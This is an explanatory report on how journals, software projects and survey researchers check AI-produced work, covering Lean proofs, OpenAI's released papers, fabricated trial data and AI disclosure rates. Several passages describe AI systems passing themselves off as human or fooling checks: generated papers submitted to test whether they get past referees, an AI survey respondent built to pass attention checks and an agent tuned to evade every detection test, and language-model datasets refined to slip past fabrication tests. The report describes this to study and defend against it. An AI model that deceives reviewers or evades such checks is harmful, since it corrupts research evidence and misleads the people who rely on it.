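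Richer discussion could mean better reviews or just longer ones, and none of these studies reports how many hours a policy saves. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that reviews of AI code took more rounds than reviews of human code, but they didn't compare projects with and without a policy.

There are no good figures for the number of submissions. The message introducing LLVM's policy, LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions (#154441)*, says AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" increased during 2025, but not by how much. A fair test of a policy's effect would compare submissions before and after it with submissions over the same period at similar projects without one, because the tools were also changing.

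Projects may be losing good contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 projects and estimated that AI-generated contributions had lowered the merge rate of one-time contributors by 18.18%, compared with what they would otherwise have expected. The drop could mean that one-time contributors now send worse work, or that maintainers have become less patient with strangers. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of any rule.

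Older research suggests that the immediate loss of code would be small. Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits. The loss of people could matter more. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, about 30% of people whose pull requests had not been accepted said that this had discouraged them. Some of them might have become maintainers, a loss that a project would notice only years later.

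A project that closes 400 pull requests a year unread could estimate part of the loss by picking 20 at random, reviewing them properly and counting how many it would have merged. If it would have merged none, it could be about 95% confident that the share worth merging was below 14%. In the earlier example, reviewing is worth the time only when that share is above a third, so 20 hours of reviewing would be enough to show that the rule saves time. If ten of the 20 were worth merging, the project should start reading such pull requests again.

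## What should a journal referee check in work made with AI?

A software maintainer can close a stranger's pull request without reading it. Journals also reject many papers after a quick look, but they send the rest to referees and ask them to judge more than correctness. A mathematics referee also says whether the theorem is new, whether the authors credit the people whose ideas they used, whether the result matters enough for the journal, and whether readers can learn from the paper.

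If a paper comes with a Lean proof, and someone trustworthy has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text, the referee knows that the theorem is true. The written argument could still be wrong, as the Navier–Stokes case showed. The kernel would also accept a theorem that someone else had already published. The code lists the lemmas it uses, but not the people who had the ideas. Weatherall and Wolfson add that a correct theorem may concern structures with no bearing on the rest of mathematics.

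Referees have never checked even correctness to a kernel's standard. In *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls it subjective whether a proof has enough detail, and notes that a proof with small, fixable errors usually still counts. Referees often have more trouble working out what an author means than finding errors. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought that flaws in an argument are fairly easy to detect once the definitions are clear, and that unclear definitions are usually the hardest part of checking.

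### What the policies change

Most publishers' rules on AI are about authorship and disclosure. Fortnow writes in *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct. COPE says an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted the same rule and told authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. *Nature* and the preprint server arXiv also ruled out AI authors that year and asked authors to report their use of language models. None of these rules changed how referees should check the work itself.

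arXiv later did change its checking. In autumn 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Timothy Chow explained that language models had made such papers too easy to produce. The rule responds to a problem that AI caused, but it applies equally to papers written without AI.

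The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) goes further. A working group published it in June, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks authors to disclose their tools, and it keeps credit and responsibility with people. It also asks mathematical organisations to demand that results from automated techniques meet "standards that address the risks raised by those techniques", such as a human description of the central arguments, formal verification "when appropriate", and outside review before submission. This rule makes checking depend on how a result was produced, but it is advice to the bodies that write policies and would bind a referee only after a journal adopted it.

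### Who should sign the paper?

A referee who doesn't follow a step writes to the author, so the dispute over AI authorship affects refereeing as well as credit. According to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, four physicists published a paper in February 2026 that listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, names only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Fortnow that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who wrote the prompts and checked the proof.

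Fortnow agrees about that paper, but thinks that once a company releases a model, the model becomes a tool and its makers no longer need to be authors. In Computational Complexity, he imagines writing a paper by email with a student who turns out to have been pasting his messages into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. He says the student should no longer be an author, but it would feel strange to publish the paper under his own name alone.

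Some mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be its author. The mathematician Michael Harris, who belonged to the working group, replies in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that the declaration's position is political and doesn't follow from a universal concept of an author. He seems right. Credit and responsibility can also be assigned separately, and a referee mostly needs someone to be responsible. A journal could let the byline credit whoever or whatever had the ideas, and separately require a named person who has read the whole paper and will answer questions about it.

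### What three withdrawals say about 722 papers

OpenAI's October release is the largest collection of AI-written mathematics available for estimating how often such papers are wrong. The company published the 722 papers on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code, although about 45% of the papers in the release did, according to Xena.

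Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors that somebody had found and OpenAI had acknowledged. No journal had refereed these papers, and a mistake in a paper that nobody has read closely would not be counted. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that the papers were at different stages of verification and that some results without Lean code "could have issues".

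The withdrawals are also poor evidence of how often the model is wrong before anyone selects its work. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the published results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds roughly to one problem, more than nine in ten problems produced no published result. Some of those attempts may have produced faulty proofs that OpenAI caught, and others no proof at all.

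All three withdrawn papers came from the group without Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean code protected the other papers, because the three shared one mistake. A single mistake that was equally likely to turn up in any of the papers would have had about a 55% chance of being in the group without Lean code. The better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalised papers is that Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

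Even then, a referee would have to check what the code proves. Paper 194 claims a fully general proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Xena reports that the main theorem in the paper's Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which is already an impressive result. A referee could accept the corollary based on the code, but would have to check the proof of the full conjecture in the usual way.

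To estimate the error rate, mathematicians could randomly pick 50 of the papers without Lean code and have specialists read every line. If they found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such papers contained a serious error that a specialist would notice. This audit would take a lot of specialists' time, which is probably why nobody has announced one.

### Errors in human mathematics

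A figure for AI papers would be more useful alongside one for human papers, but counts of published corrections have the same weakness as OpenAI's three withdrawals, because both depend on how many people looked for errors. The best-known cases do show how long an error can go unnoticed after refereeing.

In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described two of his own mistakes. One was a false lemma in a paper from the early 1990s. Other mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and relied on it, but Voevodsky found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while lecturing on the material. He replaced the lemma with a weaker one that was enough for the applications. The other was a false theorem he had published with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson posted an argument against it in 1998, but Voevodsky did not accept that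 his proof was wrong until 2013.

Voevodsky wrote that when a trusted author gives a technical argument that resembles others known to be right, hardly anyone checks it in detail. His experience of this led him to work on proof assistants. It is also a good reason not to exempt eminent people from whatever checks a journal applies to AI-made papers.

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, with hundreds of pages of text and a very large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published a version of the paper in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to verify the proof formally, which succeeded in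 2014.

Hales was a respected mathematician who was available to answer questions, and the referees wanted to finish checking his proof, but they couldn't because it was too long and relied on too much computation. A journal that made extra demands only of AI-written papers would have made none of this one. The *Annals* might reasonably have told readers which parts the referees had checked and which they had taken on trust, and a journal could do the same today for a long proof from any source.

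### What makes an AI paper harder to referee?

The mathematician Emily Riehl proposed in 2025 that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant has verified it. She said in Buzzard's thread that this was deliberately a higher standard than the one for people. In her view there is more evidence for a human proof than appears on the page, because the author understood more than they wrote down. A missing step can often be supplied, and a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake. (Voevodsky's false lemma fits this description, though his false theorem with Kapranov does not.)

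*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes reviewing for a venue that had no such standard. Kretschmer served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were obvious enough that he never sent them to outside reviewers, but the other six were harder to detect. One had positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and not noticed that the later proofs were empty.

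When a person writes a paper carelessly, it often shows on the first page, in undefined symbols or clumsy references to earlier work. Referees have used these signs to decide how closely to read the rest. A language model can write a competent introduction to a proof that doesn't exist, so referees can no longer infer much from the opening about what follows. SODA's rules made this worse, since reviewers did not have to read beyond the first ten pages.

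A referee could pick a lemma at random from the later pages and work through it. If every proof in the second half is empty, one lemma is enough to show it. This check would be much less useful for finding a sign error in one of 40 lemmas, which a single random pick would miss 39 times out of 40. But it takes little time and works just as well on a human paper whose author grew careless toward the end.

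One group of SODA authors admitted in their reply to the reviews that they had never read their own submission, so reviewers could learn nothing by asking them what a step meant. The group was testing whether a generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to use the reviews to train its model further. That training would be a learning search with the referees as the check. If it works, later papers may contain better mathematics or may just be better at satisfying those referees.

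SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule was too vague, people who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few honest authors gave enough detail to help. He wants detailed disclosure to be compulsory. Reviewers could use it to decide where to read closely, provided that authors tell the truth.

The surplus at SODA was a third of all submissions, and poor AI-heavy papers made up at least 29% of Kretschmer's pile. These figures are consistent with his suspicion that AI-written papers account for much of the increase, though one reviewer's pile is a small sample. Submissions would rise even if nobody submitted a paper without substance. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) imagines a mathematician who devises and writes every line of a proof herself, but finishes in half the time because she uses a language model to search the literature and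 look for counterexamples. If many people worked like this, journals would need more referees for papers that count as human-written by almost any definition.

### Should everyone supply a formal proof?

Chow's first reaction to Riehl's proposal was that the origin of a properly vetted argument surely doesn't matter. He also worried about a double standard, although he came to think that dislike of AI-written proofs might at least persuade more mathematicians to use proof assistants. His more lasting objection was that there is no clear line between human-made and AI-written proofs. He had served on a prize committee that chose a paper whose proof depended on a notebook for Mathematica, a program that requires a paid licence, and he had to email an author for a missing component. It was hard to say whether that proof was human-made, and the committee had to decide how far to trust it either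 way.

He added that many people will hide AI help if admitting it means months of work with a proof assistant. A rule for AI papers would also affect far more authors now than when Riehl proposed it. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had risen from 4% in April 2026. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Requiring a formal proof from everyone would avoid both problems. Nobody would need to classify papers, nobody would gain by lying, and the kernel would also catch false lemmas by famous authors. As Kevin Buzzard wrote in the thread, gaps and errors get into the literature because humans do mathematics.

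In November 2025, formal proofs seemed to take too much work for journals to require them. Chow mentioned two mathematicians who had struggled for days to get a Lean proof of a fact so simple that a combinatorics paper would omit the proof. AI systems have since made formal proofs much quicker to produce, as the 11-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But a specialist in a field whose basic definitions are missing from Mathlib still has far more to do than a number theorist. The Leiden Declaration also warns that people without access to the best AI tools will be at a disadvantage, which a universal requirement would increase.

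Referees would also have to check whether Lean code states the intended theorem. Eric Vergo, a former engineer who calls himself barely a mathematician, spent about 100 hours directing Claude Code to produce a project with more than 3,000 lines of Lean. The code compiled, but he still could not say whether it captured the theorem he had in mind. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean and Mathlib, suggested that such projects shouldn't count unless they include a short file, much like comparator's challenge, that states the main result using only Mathlib's definitions. A journal could require this file with every paper that comes with Lean code, so that the referee knows what to read.

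Riehl and Terence Tao both saw merit in a compromise for many papers, in which authors formalise only the most intricate part. Tao described a proof that takes some preparatory lemmas as axioms in Lean and justifies them in the ordinary way, by argument or by citing earlier papers. Riehl thought that authors should carry more of the burden now that mathematical text is easy to produce. The compromise would have suited the proof of the Kepler conjecture, where everyone knew which part the referees couldn't check. It would be less useful for catching errors such as a wrong sign, which can occur even in steps that nobody thinks are delicate.

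For now, a journal could reasonably ask for formal proof of the parts that its referees say they can't check, whoever wrote them. It should also be willing to reject a paper because its authors can't explain it. These rules would place extra demands on many AI-written papers and on any future proof that is as hard to referee as Hales's.

### Can readers learn from it?

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that is mostly about a different failure. Tao posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They write that companies often rush to announce solutions without taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work.

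All of this could be true even if the proofs are correct. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, whom Weatherall and Wolfson discuss, imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would doom mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs. The medallists have a similar fear about AI companies.

Tao had made a related point in Buzzard's thread a year earlier. People who find a proof learn from their failed attempts, and some of what they learn shows in how they order the argument or choose the notation. A machine-made proof can pass every test and lack all of this. Vergo replied that an AI system's failed attempts need not be lost, since its logs can record every change of strategy, while people forget and wipe their blackboards. Tao agreed that this matched his experience with AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google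 DeepMind, whose intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than its final results. A referee could therefore ask for a readable account of what the system tried and why those attempts failed, since thousands of pages of raw logs would not help.

The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but it also had critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed many times. He wrote that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret an AI system's work, as it already does for some human work. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) partly blames mathematicians. An earlier petition had complained that people working on a problem may be "forced" to abandon it when an AI system solves it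 first. Sussman asks who would force them, since a profession that valued understanding would still want to publish a different approach if it brought real insight.

His question is useful for referees. A journal that rejects a clear human proof because an unreadable AI proof came first is rewarding the proxy that the medallists complain about. The journal could treat the human proof as new if it explains something the AI proof doesn't. The same standard would count against much of OpenAI's release, since Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, find most of its written papers impenetrable. The Association for Human Mathematics responded the day after the release with its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which calls the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians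 to stop working with the company. That objection is to OpenAI's conduct, and it doesn't help a referee tell a good paper in the collection from a bad one.

### How fast to formalise

Some AI enthusiasts want to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad and colleagues, seven mathematicians and Lean specialists, share the goal but fear that haste will produce libraries nobody uses. Their main example is the sphere-packing project, where in February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results that a team of people was already working on. The team found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

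Nobody had seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorem, so a formal proof was valuable mainly if other people could build on it. Avigad and colleagues say that the Lean proof played a key role in the Navier–Stokes case, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, yet there now seems little doubt that the result is correct. Ugly code is good enough for a referee who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, and having it in a week is better than having it in five years. The case for going slowly is much stronger for a shared library, where an awkward definition makes work harder for everyone who uses it later.

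Careful formalisation can also improve the mathematics. A commenter under Fortnow's post on proofs recalls a talk in which Tao described formalising a recent theorem. When someone suggested improving a small early step, the formal version immediately gave a better constant in the final result. A referee with only the written paper would have had to follow the change through every later page.

Sources also disagree about whether journals are the right place to check AI-made work. Trombetti (2026) has built a separate site, described in *ProofForum*, where mathematicians can publicly examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, thinks that mathematics no longer needs journals, while the Leiden Declaration insists on peer-reviewed publication. A separate venue would keep AI-made papers from delaying everyone else's,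 and its readers would have chosen to read them. But it would need the same specialists who already have too many papers to referee, and they would also have to decide whether a paper belongs there or in a journal when its author used AI for half of it.

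## Why does the source matter more for data than for proofs?

A referee can check a proof by working through its steps, but can't tell from a paper whether anyone actually took a reported measurement. Suppose a paper gives a patient's blood pressure an hour after surgery as 128. That number is evidence about the patient only if it came from measuring the patient. If the author made it up, it is worthless as evidence, even if the true figure happened to be 128. A valid proof, by contrast, establishes its theorem even if the mathematician found it by luck.

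How much a dataset proves depends on how it was produced, just as a Miller–Rabin argument should convince a reader only if the author really picked its 100 numbers at random. So anyone who checks a dataset has to check its history as well as its contents. Tests of format and consistency show only that the numbers could have come from real measurements, and a competent forger makes sure that fake numbers pass them. For such a forgery $f$ is close to 1, so a checker learns little from a pass beyond the base rate.

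The source that matters here is the process of measurement, not whether a person or an AI system produced the file. A column of readings is data if an AI system recorded it from a real monitor, but not if a doctor made it up. People invented data long before language models existed, and the clearest evidence about what deeper checking finds comes from work submitted by people.

### What patient records add

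John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, decided in 2017 to analyse every randomised trial (one that assigns patients to treatments at random) submitted to it. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on the 526 that arrived between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. For the rest he had only the manuscript, which usually gives just averages and percentages.

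| What Carlisle could examine | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

He counted data as false if the authors had copied them from published work, if blocks of numbers recurred within a spreadsheet, if values were impossible or if calculations were wrong. He called a trial a zombie if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it after publication. Both labels cover honest mistakes and incompetence as well as lying, so *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* goes too far in describing the 26% as fabricated.

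Carlisle coloured the spreadsheet cells by value to show repetition, plotted columns in order and looked at how often each final digit appeared. Sometimes he could see a problem from the manuscript alone, as when one reported 32 rates, all with even numerators. More often he needed the spreadsheet, and even then the problem was hard to see. He had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal had published it, before he obtained its 536 rows of data. He noticed the copied blocks after sorting the rows by age, height and weight.

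The contrast between 44% and 2% exaggerates what the spreadsheets add, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until routine requests began in March 2019, he asked for spreadsheets mainly when something already looked wrong. It is fairer to compare all the trials from before and after that change. He found false data in 4% of the 314 earlier trials, when he had spreadsheets for 5% of them, and in 29% of the 212 later trials, when he had spreadsheets for 65%. Submissions probably didn't become seven times worse, so most of the rise must have come from looking at the spreadsheets.

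Carlisle says the most important problem with his paper is that it records his opinion. He was readier to call a trial a zombie if its authors had submitted one before, and Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, points out that no second person rated the trials. Carlisle also sometimes missed false data until he looked a second or third time. Ioannidis thinks he mostly caught clumsy work, such as large blocks cut and pasted down a column, and would have missed more skilful forgeries. If so, finding nothing wrong in a spreadsheet is only modest evidence that the trial is genuine.

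### From seven countries to everyone

From the start of 2019, *Anaesthesia* asked for patient data as soon as it received a trial from Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea or Turkey, the countries that sent it the most manuscripts. It asked for data from trials from other countries only after provisionally accepting them, according to Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*.

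According to his country-by-country counts, Carlisle examined 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries after March 2019. He found false data in 48 (44%) and called 34 of the trials zombies (31%). In the 29 spreadsheets he examined from everywhere else, he found false data in 12 (41%) but called only one trial a zombie (3%).

Neither comparison is fair, though a defender of the country rule would point to the zombie trials and a critic to the nearly equal rates of false data. Many of the 29 trials had presumably impressed the editors already, and the person classifying trials as zombies knew where each one came from. Carlisle asks whether his method magnified any bias he had against Chinese and Egyptian work. He found no false data in another 57 trials from outside the seven countries, but these came without spreadsheets, and he rarely found false data without a spreadsheet, wherever the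 trial came from.

A journal that closely checks data from only some sources learns little about the others. Ioannidis makes this point when he suggests that manipulators in the United States or Europe may hide their work better. But he also multiplies the rates Carlisle found by the number of registered trials in each country to estimate that almost 90,000 are false. For Egypt, he applies a rate from seven trials at one journal to all 6,668 registered trials.

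The journal's present rule, set out in *Position statement from the Editors of Anaesthesia and Anaesthesia Reports* (Wiles, Klein and Shelton, 2023), requires patient data for every provisionally accepted randomised trial, whatever its country. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, the journal requested the data earlier, as soon as it sent trials for peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that 59 of 68 sets of authors supplied it. Six of the 68 found errors in their own manuscripts after the request, before anyone had pointed to a problem. A rule aimed at seven countries would have prompted fewer authors to look for errors.

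Waiting until a paper is nearly accepted also makes it practical to treat everyone alike. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet. The journal accepted 18 of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues studied. At three hours each, checking those 18 would take 54 hours, while checking all 209 would take 627. But a fake that is rejected before it is checked can go to another journal. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, only three of them in *Anaesthesia*.

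### AI systems that answer surveys

Researchers who run paid online surveys have long assumed that coherent answers come from people. They add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, to catch people who aren't reading. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. A prompt of about 500 words gave it an age, income, education and home state, and it remembered its earlier answers. It imitated human mouse movements and made occasional typing mistakes. It nearly always declined tasks that few people could do, such as reciting the US Constitution.

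Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to reverse which candidate was ahead. This does not show how many fake respondents are already in poll samples.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people seldom failed and agents often failed. None of the five was an attention check. The best single test measured only how respondents typed their answers: their speed, rhythm, number of keystrokes and any pasting. Another used instructions in transparent text, which an AI agent would read but a person wouldn't see.

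Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one. Across seven survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not reliably different from that of the people tested in person. Some of the respondents who failed may be real people who pasted text or looked things up, but the flagged responses did affect the results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, and the difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses.

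One designer who knew all the tests and could practise on them built an agent that the tests never detected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is if the worry is people who cheat for the fee. The expense might not deter someone who wants to swing a poll, because 52 such responses would cost about $324, though they would also need 52 accounts that the pollster happened to sample.

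An earlier study by Prolific found a similar ranking, with lower figures. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had money at stake and had not let outsiders test the detector. The objection was reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues' independent result for Prolific makes the low figure there more believable.

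Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a single survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a platform, which also tracks each account's identity, device and past behaviour. (One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it.) Such tracking checks the source, and it seems a better defence than harder questions. But it doesn't show who wrote an answer, since a person with a genuine account can still paste in a chatbot's opinion. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question.

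Human respondents can also be dishonest. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people in other countries who fill in surveys for money. If a survey is meant to measure American opinion, their answers are also false data.

### Patients who never existed

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could invent spreadsheets good enough to get past a checker like Carlisle. According to *Fighting AI with AI*, a web page by one of the team, they generated data for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They looked for statistical signs of fabrication, then tried to remove those signs from a second set of datasets.

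The first datasets showed signs of fabrication, such as very weak correlations between variables that ought to be related. In the refined datasets, 14 of 304 statistical tests (4.6%) found such signs, about 29 percentage points fewer than before. Four refined datasets passed the whole analysis as authentic, while others still had problems such as oddly shaped distributions. Four datasets are too few to estimate a general detection rate, but anyone who knows which tests a journal runs can refine fabricated data against them in the same way.

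Some traditional tests catch mistakes that a program wouldn't make. One, called GRIM, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible. A person who makes up an average may choose an impossible one, but a model that invents 20 patients' scores and then calculates the average will not.

Suppose one in ten submitted datasets is fake and every genuine one passes the tests. If the tests catch half of the fakes, about 5% of the datasets that pass are fake. If AI tools make fakes convincing enough that nine in ten pass, that figure rises to about 9%, close to the 10% there would be with no tests.

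Inventing data is not always dishonest. Privacy rules restrict access to medical records, so for *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025), Barr, Quan and colleagues had GPT-4o generate records of surgical patients and compared the records' statistics with those of a real database. Researchers can use openly synthetic records to test software or train other AI models. Presenting the same records as observations of patients would be fraud, and the journal *Anaesthesia* treats undeclared AI-generated data as misconduct.

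Labels can get lost when people copy files, so marking every row as synthetic would be safer than saying so only in an accompanying note. Even labeled synthetic records can't show whether a new drug works, because they don't record real people taking it.

### Checks on where the numbers came from

If a forger can make the contents of a dataset look right, a journal has to ask for evidence of how the authors collected it. Some of that evidence is also easy to forge:

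| Check | What it can show | Could a forger supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the trial | Somebody announced a plan by a certain date | Yes, by filling in a form before inventing the results |
| Raw files and instrument logs | Which machine took each reading, and when | Yes, if the author holds the only copy; much harder if a hospital or manufacturer has its own |
| Interviews with the researchers | Whether they can describe what they did | One person can rehearse; several people questioned separately may contradict each other |
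| Site visit | Whether consent forms, pharmacy records and patients exist | Only with a great deal of work or with accomplices |
| Replication by another team | Whether the result holds up | No, if the second team is independent |

Registration proves little by itself. Of the 35 trials that Bramley and colleagues called problematic, a category equivalent to Carlisle's zombies, 94% were on a public register before the trial began, compared with 93% of the others. Registration does let readers see whether the authors changed the question after seeing the results.

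A co-author's name is not much better. Carlisle mentions two COVID-19 papers that journals retracted because all but one of the authors had no access to the underlying patient data.

Interviews can uncover problems that are not visible in a dataset. *Cochrane*, a 2016 commentary on medical evidence, cites a study that interviewed Chinese researchers who had described their trials as randomised. Only 7% of the trials were authentic. The researchers had often misunderstood what randomisation was, so their patients and measurements could have been real. The commentary also describes a review of a head injury treatment that had to be revised after investigators could not confirm that three of its trials had taken place.

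The harder checks depend on records that somebody other than the author controls. AI makes it easier to write a plausible instrument log, but it doesn't put a matching entry in a hospital's own system. Journals can seldom access those systems. Carlisle writes that his fellow editors spent many fruitless hours trying to reach ethics committees and regulators abroad, and that universities were often reluctant to investigate. A hospital or funder could help by agreeing, before a trial starts, to confirm basic facts such as how many patients took part.

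Replicating a study doesn't require the original researchers' cooperation, but it tests the conclusion, not the original data. If a forger correctly guesses that a drug works, a replication will confirm the forged result, while an honest small trial may fail to replicate by chance. A good replication may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the drug works, but anyone who wants to reuse the original patient records still needs to know that the patients existed.

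## Can a rule about AI work be applied when authors report their own AI use?

Usually only a paper's authors know how much of it an AI system produced, and a rule that bases checking on the source of the work can't be applied without that information. Journals and software projects mostly ask for it. They can also run software that guesses from the text or code whether AI produced it, look for traces that AI tools leave behind, or rely on signed records of how a file was made.

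### What authors say

Authors can report things the finished work doesn't show, such as where an idea came from or how many attempts failed. But they can also say nothing or make a false statement, and editors can rarely tell. Perlis, who studied disclosure at the JAMA Network's medical journals, told MedPage Today (2026) that they "simply have to trust authors to be honest".

Researchers measure disclosure by looking for these statements. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched 1.8 million engineering articles for three standard wordings, so it missed disclosures worded differently. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened all 152 new preprints from one September week in two branches of mathematics. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined papers from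 two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) scanned the commit messages and pull requests of 11 quantum-computing projects and 8 other scientific projects written in Python.

| Work | Share with a disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering articles, 2024 | 1.1% | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* |
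| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | same |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% | same |
| Mathematics preprints, April 2026 | 4% | Abrishami |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 25% | same |
| Mathematics preprints in two fields, September 2026 | 40% | De Bie |
| Pull requests in the median quantum project, 2026 | 0.43% | *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* |
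| Pull requests in the median other project, 2026 | 4.56% | same |

Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a figure of 17% for biology preprints, published in October.

Disclosure rates differ partly because only some publishers and projects ask for disclosure. Most of the engineering statements appear in Elsevier journals, and Elsevier asks for a separate declaration. All eight of the other Python projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do. One person can also largely determine a project's rate. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 carry a disclosure, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

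Actual AI use is almost certainly higher than authors report. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) gives that figure for papers published in December 2025, far above earlier estimates. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) summarises a study of journal papers since 2023 by He and Bu, who found that about 70% of journals had AI policies but only 76 of more than 75,000 papers, about 0.1%, disclosed any use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that AI use was disclosed in only one in 40 of the papers where He and Bu suspected it.

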